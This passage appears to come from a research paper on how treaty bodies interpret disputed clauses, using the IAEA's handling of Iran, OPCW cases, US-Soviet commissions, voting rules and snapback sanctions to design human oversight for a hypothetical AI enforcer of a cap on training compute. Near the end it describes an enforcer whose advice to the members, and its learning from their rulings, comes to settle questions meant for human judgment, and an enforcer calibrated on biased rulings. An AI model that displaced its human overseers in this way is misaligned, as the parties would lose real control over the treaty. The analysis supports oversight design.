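*China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, calls the 2025 finding politically motivated and the referral legally baseless. The three governments also warned against politicising what should remain "a technical matter". In the statement, that phrase concerns a separate demand that the Director General report on Iran's compliance with the restored UN resolutions, although Arms Control Today applies it to the referral.

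Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), put the charge more bluntly that day in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, calling the draft resolution "a political tool, not a technical document". He argued that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of even a gram of material. He also argued that the bombing had made inspection impossible, citing Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which deal with impossibility of performance and fundamental changes of circumstances.

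The method of substitution from Section 2 helps sort these arguments. The argument about evidence is interpretive. Both sides accept that the agency has not verified any diversion, so the result depends on whether failing to cooperate is enough for non-compliance. The Board's reading fits the text better, because Article 19 of Iran's agreement allows a report when the agency cannot verify non-diversion. Carlson also treats refusal to cooperate as a sufficient ground by itself.

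The argument from impossibility cannot excuse the failures behind the 2025 finding, which all came before the attacks, but it does bear on the inspections that Iran has refused since. Najafi pointed out that the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sponsored the resolution, replied in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency sees no current safety reason to stay away and could return at short notice. Inspectors could assess that factual claim, but whether a war can suspend a safeguards agreement at all is a question of meaning for lawyers. The Board settled it without hearing from a court.

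In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the resolution's sponsors answered the charge of politicisation. They argued that the resolution served "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the Statute to report non-compliance once it has found it. They listed the occasions when the Board had waited and said that patience had not improved Iran's cooperation.

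This is a good reply to the claim that reporting Iran was an abuse, but it is awkward for the sponsors, because if the duty was mandatory, the Board was not entitled to hold the report back for 15 months as an incentive to negotiate. The delay was possible because the Statute sets no deadline for the report. The politics were therefore at least as visible in the timing as in the finding. Iran's spokesman also noted, correctly, that about a third of the Board had not supported the resolution. Of the 35 members, 12 voted against, abstained or did not vote, but the resolution still had enough support to pass under the voting rule.

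### The chemical weapons route

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains something close to a referral clause. Article VIII requires the OPCW's technical secretariat to inform the Executive Council of "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it found during inspections and could not resolve with the state concerned. The clause sets no threshold, so any unresolved doubt is supposed to go to the Council.

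The Conference of all the parties elects the Council's 41 members for two years, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The Council can ask a state to fix a problem by a set date. If the state does not, the Council can recommend under Article XII that the Conference suspend some of the state's rights. In especially grave cases, the Council or the Conference can take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

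Decisions of substance in the Council need two-thirds of all its members, which is 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under this rule, the IAEA Board would need 24 of its 35 votes. The 2006 report would still have passed, but the 2005 finding and all three of the recent resolutions on Iran in the table would have failed, the last by one vote.

Governments can also raise doubts themselves under Article IX, and the Convention does set deadlines for this. A party can put a question directly to another party, which has 10 days to answer, or go through the Council, which must forward the question within 24 hours and pass on the answer within 24 hours of receiving it. A party that is still dissatisfied can ask for further clarification, a group of experts from the secretariat or a special session of the Council. If its doubts remain after 60 days, it can ask for a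 special session of the Conference. Separately, it can demand a challenge inspection, which the Council can stop only by a three-quarters vote. No party has ever asked for one.

The deadlines in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention can force a government to respond, but a useful answer still depends on its goodwill. In October 2021, 45 parties used the article to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the required 10 days, largely with questions of its own.

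### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. After reports of further attacks, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

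At a special session of the Conference in June 2018, the parties then voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this went beyond the Convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. The vote in effect interpreted what the treaty allowed the secretariat to do, and the parties that lost never accepted it.

The new team's first report, in April 2020, concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team did not act as a court and left governments to decide the consequences. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. The decision needed 28 votes and received 29. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, and nine members abstained.

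Syria did not comply. In April 2021, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. No party had lost its rights before, though the penalty was mild for the use of nerve gas. Still, the parties could act despite the deadlock in the Security Council, because the Convention gives the Conference its own sanction, which no member can veto. The IAEA Board has weaker options if the Security Council does nothing, since withholding the agency's assistance matters little to a state that has stopped cooperating.

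### Settling a meaning by vote

The Syrian case was mostly about facts, but the OPCW's clearest ruling on a question of meaning concerns police use of drugs. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for some purposes, including "law enforcement including domestic riot control", with tear gas the obvious example. The text does not settle whether police may also spray drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, which can make people unconscious and stop their breathing. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died.

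In December 2021, on the Council's recommendation, the Conference declared that the aerosolised use of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The decision closed a gap in general terms without accusing anyone, 19 years after the 2002 Moscow theatre siege.

It is unclear how far the decision binds the ten parties that voted against it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take into account later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and a majority vote is not obviously an agreement between all of them. In 2014, in a dispute over Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions as such an agreement because some parties, including Japan, had not supported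 them.

An AI enforcer would face this problem immediately. Suppose the interpretive body rules by 85 votes to 10 that linked training runs count as one run, and State A is among the ten. Unless the treaty makes majority rulings binding on the minority, the enforcer would have to decide for itself whether the ruling applied to State A, which is the kind of question it is supposed to refer to humans.

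### Tear gas in Ukraine

The use of tear gas in the war in Ukraine is a case where the text is fairly clear but nobody with authority has established the facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas, but Article I forbids riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The treaty doesn't define the phrase, and governments have argued about borderline cases such as rescue missions behind enemy lines. Dropping gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers out clearly falls under the ban.

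Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas as a weapon thousands of times. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had done so and had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of similar conduct. OPCW experts visited Ukraine at its request, and in three reports between November 2024 and June 2025 they confirmed the tear gas CS in material from the front line. Their mandate did not include identifying which side had used it.

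The Council had made no finding against Russia when the third report appeared, even though Russia had lost its seat after failing to win re-election in 2023. This suggests that the missing attribution mattered more than a hostile vote. Under the sorting rules in Section 2, the enforcer should send such a case to inspectors, but this works only if the treaty lets them answer the question that decides the case.

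### What carries over to an AI enforcer

For decades, staff in both organisations have reported findings and left the judging to members, even when the members disagreed sharply. IAEA staff told the Board what they had found in Iran and what they could not determine, and the Board drew the legal conclusion. The Board's resolutions list Iran's failures at length but do not explain why they amount to non-compliance when South Korea's did not. If an AI enforcer's interpretive body ruled this way, the enforcer could not extrapolate from its rulings.

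The delays would be too long for a case like State A's. The Board took 32 months to report Iran the first time, and the second time it took 15 months after finding non-compliance. Members of these bodies chose to wait, usually in the hope of a negotiated settlement. The bodies were not overloaded, so the queue formula in Section 4 does not explain the delays, and adding panels would not have shortened them.

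The votes followed alliances closely, though not completely. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006, when they had better relations with the West, and voted against doing so in 2026. Only Burkina Faso and Niger, both military regimes with close ties to Moscow, joined them in voting against the recent resolutions on Iran. Still, some members seem to respond to events. Under the Statute, Board members serve until the agency's annual conference in the autumn, so the same governments voted in June and in early September 2026. Iran let no inspector into the bombed sites in those three months, and in September two more members voted in favour and two fewer abstained than in June. Lobbying could also explain such a small shift.

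This makes an enforcer harder to calibrate. Section 3 proposed adjusting the enforcer's estimates to match the body's past rulings. If the body is lenient with its members' friends, an enforcer trained on those rulings will learn to predict that leniency. It would report a lower chance of a breach for a well-connected state than for an isolated one on identical facts, and refer or clear cases accordingly.

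One remedy would be for members to answer the enforcer's test questions with the countries' names removed. The enforcer would calibrate against these answers before it starts work, and the organisation would later compare them with the body's rulings in real cases. If members find a breach in 60% of the anonymous cases but in only 30% of similar real cases that involve a powerful party, the difference is a rough measure of how much politics has affected the rulings. With only a handful of real cases a year, as at the IAEA, it would take a long time to measure the difference with any precision.

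## Choosing the members, voting rule and powers of the human body

Anonymous test questions can measure how far politics sways an interpretive body, and designers can limit that sway by choosing who sits on the body and how the members vote. In a commission of the parties, delegates of the states in dispute negotiate an answer. A political council, such as the IAEA Board, is larger and includes governments with no part in the dispute. The members of a court or arbitral panel decide without instructions from a government. An expert panel consists of scientists and engineers who know the subject but may have no legal training.

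### Two commissioners in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission of the parties, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972 under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The commission also covered a companion agreement on offensive weapons. There was no outside judge. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each government judged the other's compliance for itself and used the commission to raise its doubts.

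The Standing Consultative Commission's mandate covered questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could raise a doubt without alleging a breach. Each side sent a commissioner and a deputy, who met their counterparts at least twice a year. They had little freedom to act independently. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the American side worked under instructions the President had approved.

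The proceedings were secret unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Two American commissioners defended this secrecy in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Robert Buchheim said it made the exchanges candid, and Sidney Graybeal said it let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. The US government did tell several congressional committees what the commission had agreed.

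A State Department list in the hearing record describes the disputes. In 1973 American intelligence spotted new Soviet silos that might have been illegal missile launchers. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and by early 1977 the United States had enough evidence to close the matter. That dispute was about facts, but another, over a radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, was about what the treaty meant. The treaty allowed test radars only at "current or additionally agreed" ranges, and nobody had settled whether Kamchatka was a current one. The Soviets confirmed that it was, and that they had only one other. The commission then agreed on a clarification of how either side could establish more ranges.

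The commission could not supply a rule that the negotiators had failed to agree on. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons barred converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviets had refused to define "heavy". The United States announced its own definition on the last day of the talks. When the Soviets deployed a much larger "light" missile, the SS-19, the Americans complained but accepted that the deployment broke no agreed provision. The commission left the problem to the negotiators of the next treaty, who defined heavy missiles by weight.

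The commission also failed to settle the dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, and this one did neither. When the United States raised it in 1983, the Soviets called it a space-tracking radar and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made it legal. Their delegates later conceded in the commission that it was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. Podvig and Woolf credit the commission with giving both sides a common understanding of the problem, but Moscow gave way only in September 1989, and for political reasons. It wanted further arms treaties, and American officials had warned that the Senate might not approve one.

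### Loosening a limit in private

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a similar body, the Joint Commission. Its eight members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU's foreign policy chief. They decided most matters by consensus and kept their work confidential unless they agreed otherwise.

The deal capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The commission decided that some uranium in waste and laboratory residue did not count towards the cap, because Iran could not practically recover it. It also let Iran keep some shielded chambers for handling radioactive material that were larger than the deal allowed. In September 2016 David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, revealed these decisions and called them secret exemptions. They argued that without the exemptions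 Iran would not have met its obligations by the day it received sanctions relief.

The Obama administration denied that the commission had relaxed any commitment. It said the commission was doing its job by answering technical questions that the text had left open. The administration seems right about the uranium, since material that nobody can recover adds nothing to a weapons programme, but the larger chambers look more like an exception than a clarification. The critics had a stronger point about secrecy, because outsiders could not judge the two decisions until someone leaked them. The commission's decisions became public that December.

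Podvig and Woolf describe a clearer case of loosening. START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, prohibited adding warheads to existing types of missile and required new types to differ substantially from old ones. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors needed to tell the two apart by sight but could not, so the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container. The new missile allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have, and by all indications both governments knew that it could count as a violation.

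Consensus protects the members of a commission only from each other. That matters little if no other state has a stake in the rule. In the MIRI draft, though, two governments would interpret a treaty meant for the whole world. If both wanted larger models, they could agree to count only a tenth of a teacher model's computation.

### How the voting rule decides State A's case

Suppose State A is one of the two founding members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. If the enforcer asks the Council to find that State A's linked runs broke the cap, State A votes no and blocks the finding. If inspectors must approve the second run before it starts, as the draft also requires, the rival's inspector can refuse and the run cannot start. The governments and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the treaty requires agreement to stop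 a run or to allow one.

Scher and colleagues include a way around a deadlock. The head of the technical body can change the computing thresholds at once if inaction would pose a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the Council's approval. A temporary cap of 0.5 × 10^24 operations would make State A's 20-day run illegal by itself. But the draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear whether State A could use its veto during the 30 days. The Council would have to settle that question by consensus too.

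A larger council is harder for one member to block. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten are elected by region. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. To block a finding there, State A would need seven other members to withhold their support.

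The voting threshold matters as much as the number of seats. Suppose that each of the 15 members has a 55% chance of reading the clause against State A, independently of the rest. The chance of a ruling against State A is then about 65% under a simple majority, 26% under a two-thirds rule and 1 in 8,000 under unanimity. Real members vote in blocs, so the true figures would differ, but the enforcer's estimate of 55% for State A still makes sense only for a particular voting rule. The parties should therefore fix the rule before anyone calibrates the enforcer on test questions.

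An odd number of members voting by simple majority will always produce an answer on questions of meaning. Under a two-thirds rule, a vote of nine to six would leave "any training run" as unclear as before. The parties could still require two-thirds for a heavy penalty, since failing to agree would simply mean no penalty.

Two rivals could also add a neutral member with a casting vote. If each rival always votes for itself, the neutral member decides every dispute alone, so the rivals' main contest becomes who that member is. With three neutral members instead of one, at least two of them must agree. If each neutral member independently misreads a clause 10% of the time, a single member gets 10% of disputes wrong, while a majority of three gets only about 3% wrong.

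Voting rules can also settle in advance who wins a certain kind of dispute. The Iran deal normally required consensus, but five of the eight votes were enough to decide on inspectors' access to suspicious sites. The United States, the three European countries and the EU held five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access even by voting together.

### Members with a stake in the case

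The MIRI draft's articles on the Council and on disputes contain no rule against a member voting in its own case. The draft allows a party to sabotage or bomb another's data centre as a last resort, and the Council reviews afterwards whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. A founding member that had carried out such an attack could block a finding against itself.

A body that requires unanimity can let the disputing parties take part and argue their case without giving them a veto. In 1925 the Council of the League of Nations had to settle the border between Turkey and Iraq, and it asked the Permanent Court of International Justice how it should vote. The Court advised that the decision had to be unanimous, but that the votes of the disputing parties did not count.

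Barring the parties to a case from voting would not work in a council of two. If State A is accused and cannot vote, its rival decides alone, and if the rival brought the complaint, it cannot vote either and nobody is left. A council of 15 would still have 13 members after both sides step aside, and seven votes would make a majority. If only the accused steps aside, 14 remain, and the treaty needs a rule for ties.

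It is less clear how far the exclusion should extend. State A's allies have a stake in the result, but excluding every ally and rival could leave few or no members to vote. General questions affect everyone. For example, a ruling on distillation would bind all the parties that train models. It seems sensible to let every member vote when the body answers a general question in advance, and to exclude only the accused and the accuser once there is a case.

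### Evidence, reasons and binding force

An enforcer can decide a question of meaning in how it describes the facts. If it reported that State A "continued its training run" on the second model, it would have answered the question it was supposed to refer to the body. The body therefore needs the power to reject such a description. It has less reason to repeat the inspectors' work. The treaty could require members to accept measurements, such as the number of operations, unless a party shows a clear error. In that case, they would send the matter back to the secretariat. Members would decide for themselves any finding that depends on what a treaty term means.

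The members also need to see the evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Podvig and Woolf recount that the United States raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the treaty's commission did not formally take them up until late 2016. The United States named the missile a year later and never showed Russia or the public its proof that the missile had been tested at a banned range. The treaty ended in 2019. Neither government was firmly committed to it by then, so better evidence might not have saved it, but the two never had an agreed set of facts to discuss. An enforcer should base penalties only on evidence that the members can examine, in private if necessary.

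Secrecy is easier to defend for the body's deliberations than for its rulings. The Standing Consultative Commission's later regulations, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1997), kept proceedings private but let the parties publish the agreements they adopted. A treaty with an AI enforcer should require the body to publish its rulings and the reasons for them. The enforcer needs the reasons to apply a ruling to the next case, and other parties need them to detect any quiet loosening of the treaty's rules. The body could put sensitive details about State A's models in a confidential annex.

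Rulings should also be binding. The old commission could agree on procedures, such as those for dismantling weapons that took effect in 1974, but some of its work on what the treaty allowed needed further approval. In 1997 it finished two agreed statements on newer missile defences. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, its delegations then sent the texts to their governments for approval. The statements had still not taken effect when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. An enforcer cannot wait that long, so a ruling has to bind it at once. The treaty should state that rulings also bind the parties that voted against them, to avoid the doubt surrounding the chemical weapons decision on police use of drugs.

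### When the interpreter drifts

Governments may hesitate to give such power to independent judges, who could gradually read into the treaty things that nobody agreed to. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states might then leave the treaty. A state can also disable the court, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. It complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, and it blocked the appointment of new members. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals.

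If the drafters tried to prevent drift by fixing the meaning of every term at signature, technology would soon make those definitions outdated. The parties to the ABM Treaty foresaw this problem and agreed to discuss limits on any future defences "based on other physical principles", according to an account on Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace archive. The 1997 statements likewise dealt with defences against shorter-range missiles, sorted by speed.

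A cap on training would become outdated faster. Suppose developers start selling models that keep adjusting their parameters while customers use them. Read literally, the MIRI draft's definition would put each model in a training run that never ends, and a popular model would eventually exceed the cap through ordinary use. Someone has to decide whether the definition covers this, and keeping its old meaning is also a decision. *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that an authoritative interpreter can bring "reasoned flexibility" to a treaty without losing cohesion.

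The parties can keep that flexibility and still correct a ruling they dislike. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, private investors could sue governments before arbitrators, and some arbitrators read the promise of "fair and equitable treatment" broadly. In 2001 the three governments issued a joint interpretation that narrowed the promise, and the agreement made such interpretations binding on later tribunals. An AI treaty could let two-thirds of the parties outside the dispute replace a ruling. The change should apply only to future conduct, so that a majority cannot turn a lawful training run into a violation after the fact.

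The danger of drift is greater when one body can both interpret and rewrite a rule. In the MIRI draft, an expert division would answer questions about which AI research is restricted, and could also modify the definition of restricted research. A Council member could veto the change, but the division might still respond to a researcher's question about the rule by changing the rule.

### AI advice to the members

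Members will want help from AI, if only because the parties' lawyers will have it. This changes little in a commission of the parties, where delegates argue for their own governments. FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* let each side bring whatever advisers and experts it thought necessary, and delegates can use AI in the same way. AI help matters more for judges and neutral experts, because the parties rely on their independent judgment.

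*Treaty-Following AI* advises lawyers who interpret international law to limit their use of AI and form their own arguments, to avoid "self-reinforcing interpretative loops". The loop would be more direct if the body's members took advice from the enforcer itself. Suppose the enforcer gives a 55% probability to the reading that counts State A's linked runs as one, and refers the question. The members ask it for an analysis, find its argument persuasive and rule that way. The enforcer learns from the ruling and gives the same reading 65% in the next similar case. After a few rounds it stops referring such cases. The human rulings would be consistent, but the enforcer's first guess would have settled the question.

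If the enforcer advised the members on what a clause means, it would defeat the purpose of referral, even if the advice were good. The parties agreed to let people choose between the readings the text leaves open, and the members would instead be approving a machine's choice. The enforcer can still explain how it measured something, as long as it answers in writing and the parties can see the answer.

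A separate adviser is easier to justify. It could search past rulings, translate documents and present the strongest case for each reading. It would not be fully independent, because models from different developers share much of their training data. *Treaty-Following AI* also cites a concern of Deeks and Hollis that a model may give more weight to a legal view that appears often in its training data than to a rarer but more authoritative one. Limiting the adviser to the treaty's own records would help with this problem. Members should write down a provisional view before they consult the adviser, and the ruling should disclose how they used it.

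A total ban on AI advisers would better protect members' independence, but members might then miss flaws that an adviser would have found in the long, polished briefs the parties prepared with AI. If members do use an adviser, the treaty organisation can check for undue influence by giving it to some panels and not others, and comparing their rulings on the same test questions.

### Which body for which question

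No single type of body does well on every criterion, but the parties can divide the work. An expert panel could handle technical definitions, such as how to count operations. A small standing court with neutral members could decide questions like State A's, and a council of the parties could keep the power to replace its rulings by a two-thirds vote. The court would have to work much faster than the EU's, whose preliminary rulings take well over a year. A commission of the parties would still be useful for raising doubts in private before they become cases.

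| Type of body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of the parties | Quick if both sides want a solution; the Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years | Strong, since each side brings its own specialists | None; delegates follow instructions | Very high if a member is accused |
| Larger political council | Can vote within days, but members often choose to wait | Depends on the secretariat | Low; votes tend to follow alliances | Low under a simple majority, higher under two-thirds |
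| Standing court or arbitral panel | Often more than a year, unless the treaty sets deadlines and provides spare capacity | Strong in law; needs technical advisers | High if governments cannot instruct or remove members | Low when it sits, but governments can block appointments |
| Expert panel | Probably quick on technical questions | Strong in science; weak in law | Depends on who appoints and pays the experts | Low under majority voting |

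## Setting deadlines and deciding what applies while a question is pending

Any court needs time to decide, and some rule has to apply to State A in the meantime. Because State A's second run ends in 20 days, this interim rule may matter more than a ruling issued afterward.

A government that loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization can put the panel's report on hold indefinitely by appealing, because the Appellate Body, which would hear the appeal, is out of action. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore, and kept the ban.

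### Four rules to choose from

The parties can pick one of four pending rules, or different ones for different clauses:

- **The conduct continues.** State A carries on until the interpretive body rules.
- **The conduct stops.** State A suspends the disputed activity and nothing else, whichever way the enforcer leans.
- **The enforcer acts provisionally.** It applies the treaty's penalty at once, and State A receives compensation if the ruling clears it.
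- **The enforcer follows its best reading.** It acts on the reading it considers more likely and pays nothing if the body later disagrees.

The rule that applies while a question is pending should depend on which mistakes the parties can reverse. A wrongly imposed fine is easy to refund and a wrongly waived one is easy to collect later, so the enforcer can follow its best reading of the treaty. The conduct should continue if only a wrongful stop would do lasting harm, and be frozen if only wrongly allowing it would. Sometimes neither mistake is reversible, as when one data centre both trains a model near the cap and runs hospital systems. No such rule works well in these cases, so the treaty should require a ruling within days.

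International courts use a similar test for interim measures, which are orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. The International Court of Justice looks for a plausible right and a real, imminent risk of irreparable harm. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, because the authorities had not told him of his right to consular help. The Court issued an order within about a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. The Court did not rule that such orders are binding until 2001. An AI treaty should state from the start that the rule that applies while a question is pending is binding.

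Under Article 1134 of NAFTA, a tribunal hearing an investment dispute could issue orders to protect evidence, but it could not order a government to suspend the measure the investor was challenging. This was reasonable because the investor's loss was financial, and the tribunal could award damages with interest at the end. If a treaty on AI training had the same rule, a disputed training run could finish before the tribunal ruled.

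### State A's run under each rule

Even if the two runs count in full as one, the total does not reach the cap until the second run has used 0.3 × 10^24 operations, which happens on day 10 at a steady pace. Until then State A is within the cap on every reading, provided the cap applies to computation already used and not to computation planned. A freeze can therefore wait until day 10, and if the ruling comes before then, waiting for it will not have delayed State A's run.

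The table assumes that the enforcer refers the question on the day the run starts and the body answers on day 90.

| Pending rule | The run | If the ruling clears State A | If the ruling finds a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct continues | Finishes on day 20 | Nobody has lost anything | The model has existed for 70 days |
| Conduct stops on day 10 | Halts half-finished | State A finishes 80 days late | State A never completed the model |
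| Provisional suspension | Halts at once | State A finishes 90 days late, with compensation | The suspension stands |
| Best reading, with a breach at 55% | Halts at once | State A finishes 90 days late, without compensation | The suspension stands |
| Best reading, had the estimate been 45% | Finishes on day 20 | Nobody has lost anything | The model has existed for 70 days |

A late ruling is useless for this run if the conduct continues, including when the enforcer allows it because its best reading favours State A. The body could still punish State A or order it to delete the model, but copies are easy to hide and the engineers would keep what they had learned. Another problem with following the best reading is that a small change in the enforcer's estimate, from 45% to 55%, reverses what happens before the ruling.

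Stopping the run can also make a ruling worthless to the winner. After 80 days State A's model may be out of date, and money cannot easily restore a lost lead. The cost of idle hardware is small by comparison. The second run would need about 350 chips like Nvidia's H100, running at half their top speed. Renting them for 80 days at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $1.3 million to $2 million, and State A could use them for other permitted work in the meantime.

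For State A, a freeze seems better than a provisional penalty. A penalty marks a government as a violator before anyone with authority has found a breach, and compensation does not fully repair that. A freeze that applies to every party with a pending question does not imply that any of them is guilty. It also gives State A less reason to stall. To keep the interpretive body from stalling, the treaty could make the organisation pay for the freeze after day 30.

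A variant would let State A finish the run but have inspectors seal the model, so that nobody could use or copy it until the ruling. That would avoid most of the delay. But it would work only if the seals held, and it would not address any fear that the model could be dangerous during training.

### What happens when a deadline passes

A deadline has little force unless the text provides for what follows if the members fail to act. Existing clauses differ widely on this.

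| Clause | Time allowed | If the members do not act | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours to stop it | The inspection goes ahead | Nobody has requested one |
| Test-ban inspection | 96 hours to approve it | There is no inspection | None, as the treaty is not in force |
| NAFTA Article 1132 | 60 days to interpret an exception | The tribunal decides | Little, if any |
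| Security Council resolution 2231 | 30 days to keep sanctions relief | The sanctions return | A disputed attempt in 2020; sanctions restored in 2025 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest clause. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets the Executive Council stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so and consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion takes part. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the Council's deliberations "shall not delay" it. Under this reverse voting rule, absent and undecided members help the requesting state. Access can still be slow, because the inspected state has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside the perimeter.

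Governments have preferred to ask questions, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might provoke a request for an inspection in return. As a result, nobody knows whether the rule would work in a real dispute between major powers.

The test-ban treaty, in the text published by CTBTO (2023), has the opposite default. An inspection needs at least 30 votes from the 51 members of its Executive Council within 96 hours of the request. The staff start preparing before the vote, as soon as the request is in order, and the state under suspicion has 72 hours to explain itself. If the Council approves, the team must arrive within six days of the request; otherwise preparations stop. An AI treaty should also let preparations start before the vote, since this risks only some wasted effort.

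Once the inspection is under way, the default changes. The team reports within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all the members, 26 votes, decides within 72 hours to end it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a new majority in favour. It is sensible to require approval for a new intrusion but let an already approved step continue unless members object. The organisation has rehearsed inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but rehearsals cannot show how governments would vote.

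Reverse voting, in which a measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it, can change the result without changing anyone's opinion. In the council of 15 from Section 6, each member has a 55% chance of reading the clause against State A. A suspension that needs ten votes to take effect would do so about 26% of the time, but one that takes effect unless ten members vote to stop it would stand about 92% of the time. Reverse voting gives great power to whoever proposes the suspension, which here is the enforcer, so an AI treaty should use it for a temporary freeze but require an ordinary vote for a lasting penalty.

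Under NAFTA's Article 1132, a government that defended a measure as falling under an exception in the agreement's annexes could have the tribunal refer the question to the Free Trade Commission, made up of ministers from Canada, Mexico and the United States. The Commission had 60 days to give a binding interpretation. If it gave none, the tribunal decided the question itself. The governments issued the best-known interpretation, on fair treatment in 2001, on their own initiative rather than through this procedure.

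The useful part of Article 1132 is its fallback. The three governments had the chance to answer a question first, but they could not block the case by staying silent, because the question then passed to other people. If an AI treaty returned unanswered questions to the enforcer, members could avoid an awkward ruling against a powerful state by letting the deadline pass. It would be better to send those questions to a small standing panel.

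### Sanctions that returned without a vote in favour

Reverse voting had its most consequential test in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, provided for lifting the Council's earlier sanctions and for restoring them through a procedure known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" (text quoted in Sievers and Daws, 2015, *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*). The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions relief, and its president had to submit one if no member did so within ten days. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution, the sanctions returned.

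Snapback reversed the usual effect of a veto, so that a single veto was enough to restore sanctions rather than block them. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected that others could one day use the device to defeat an American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that the permanent members had all accepted the mechanism and could veto any future copy of it. A treaty can rely on the same kind of consent, since the parties would need to agree to reverse voting only once, when they signed.

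France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They said they would use the 30 days to seek an agreement with Iran on extending the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025) explains that they could also have ended the process by reporting that the issue was resolved. Sanctions relief stayed in place during those 30 days, so the resolution set both a deadline and a rule for what applied in the meantime.

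The draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four votes on 19 September, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months also received four votes, with nine against (United Nations, *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote*). The sanctions returned on 27 September. If the Council had needed to vote for new sanctions, the same nine members might have supported them, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

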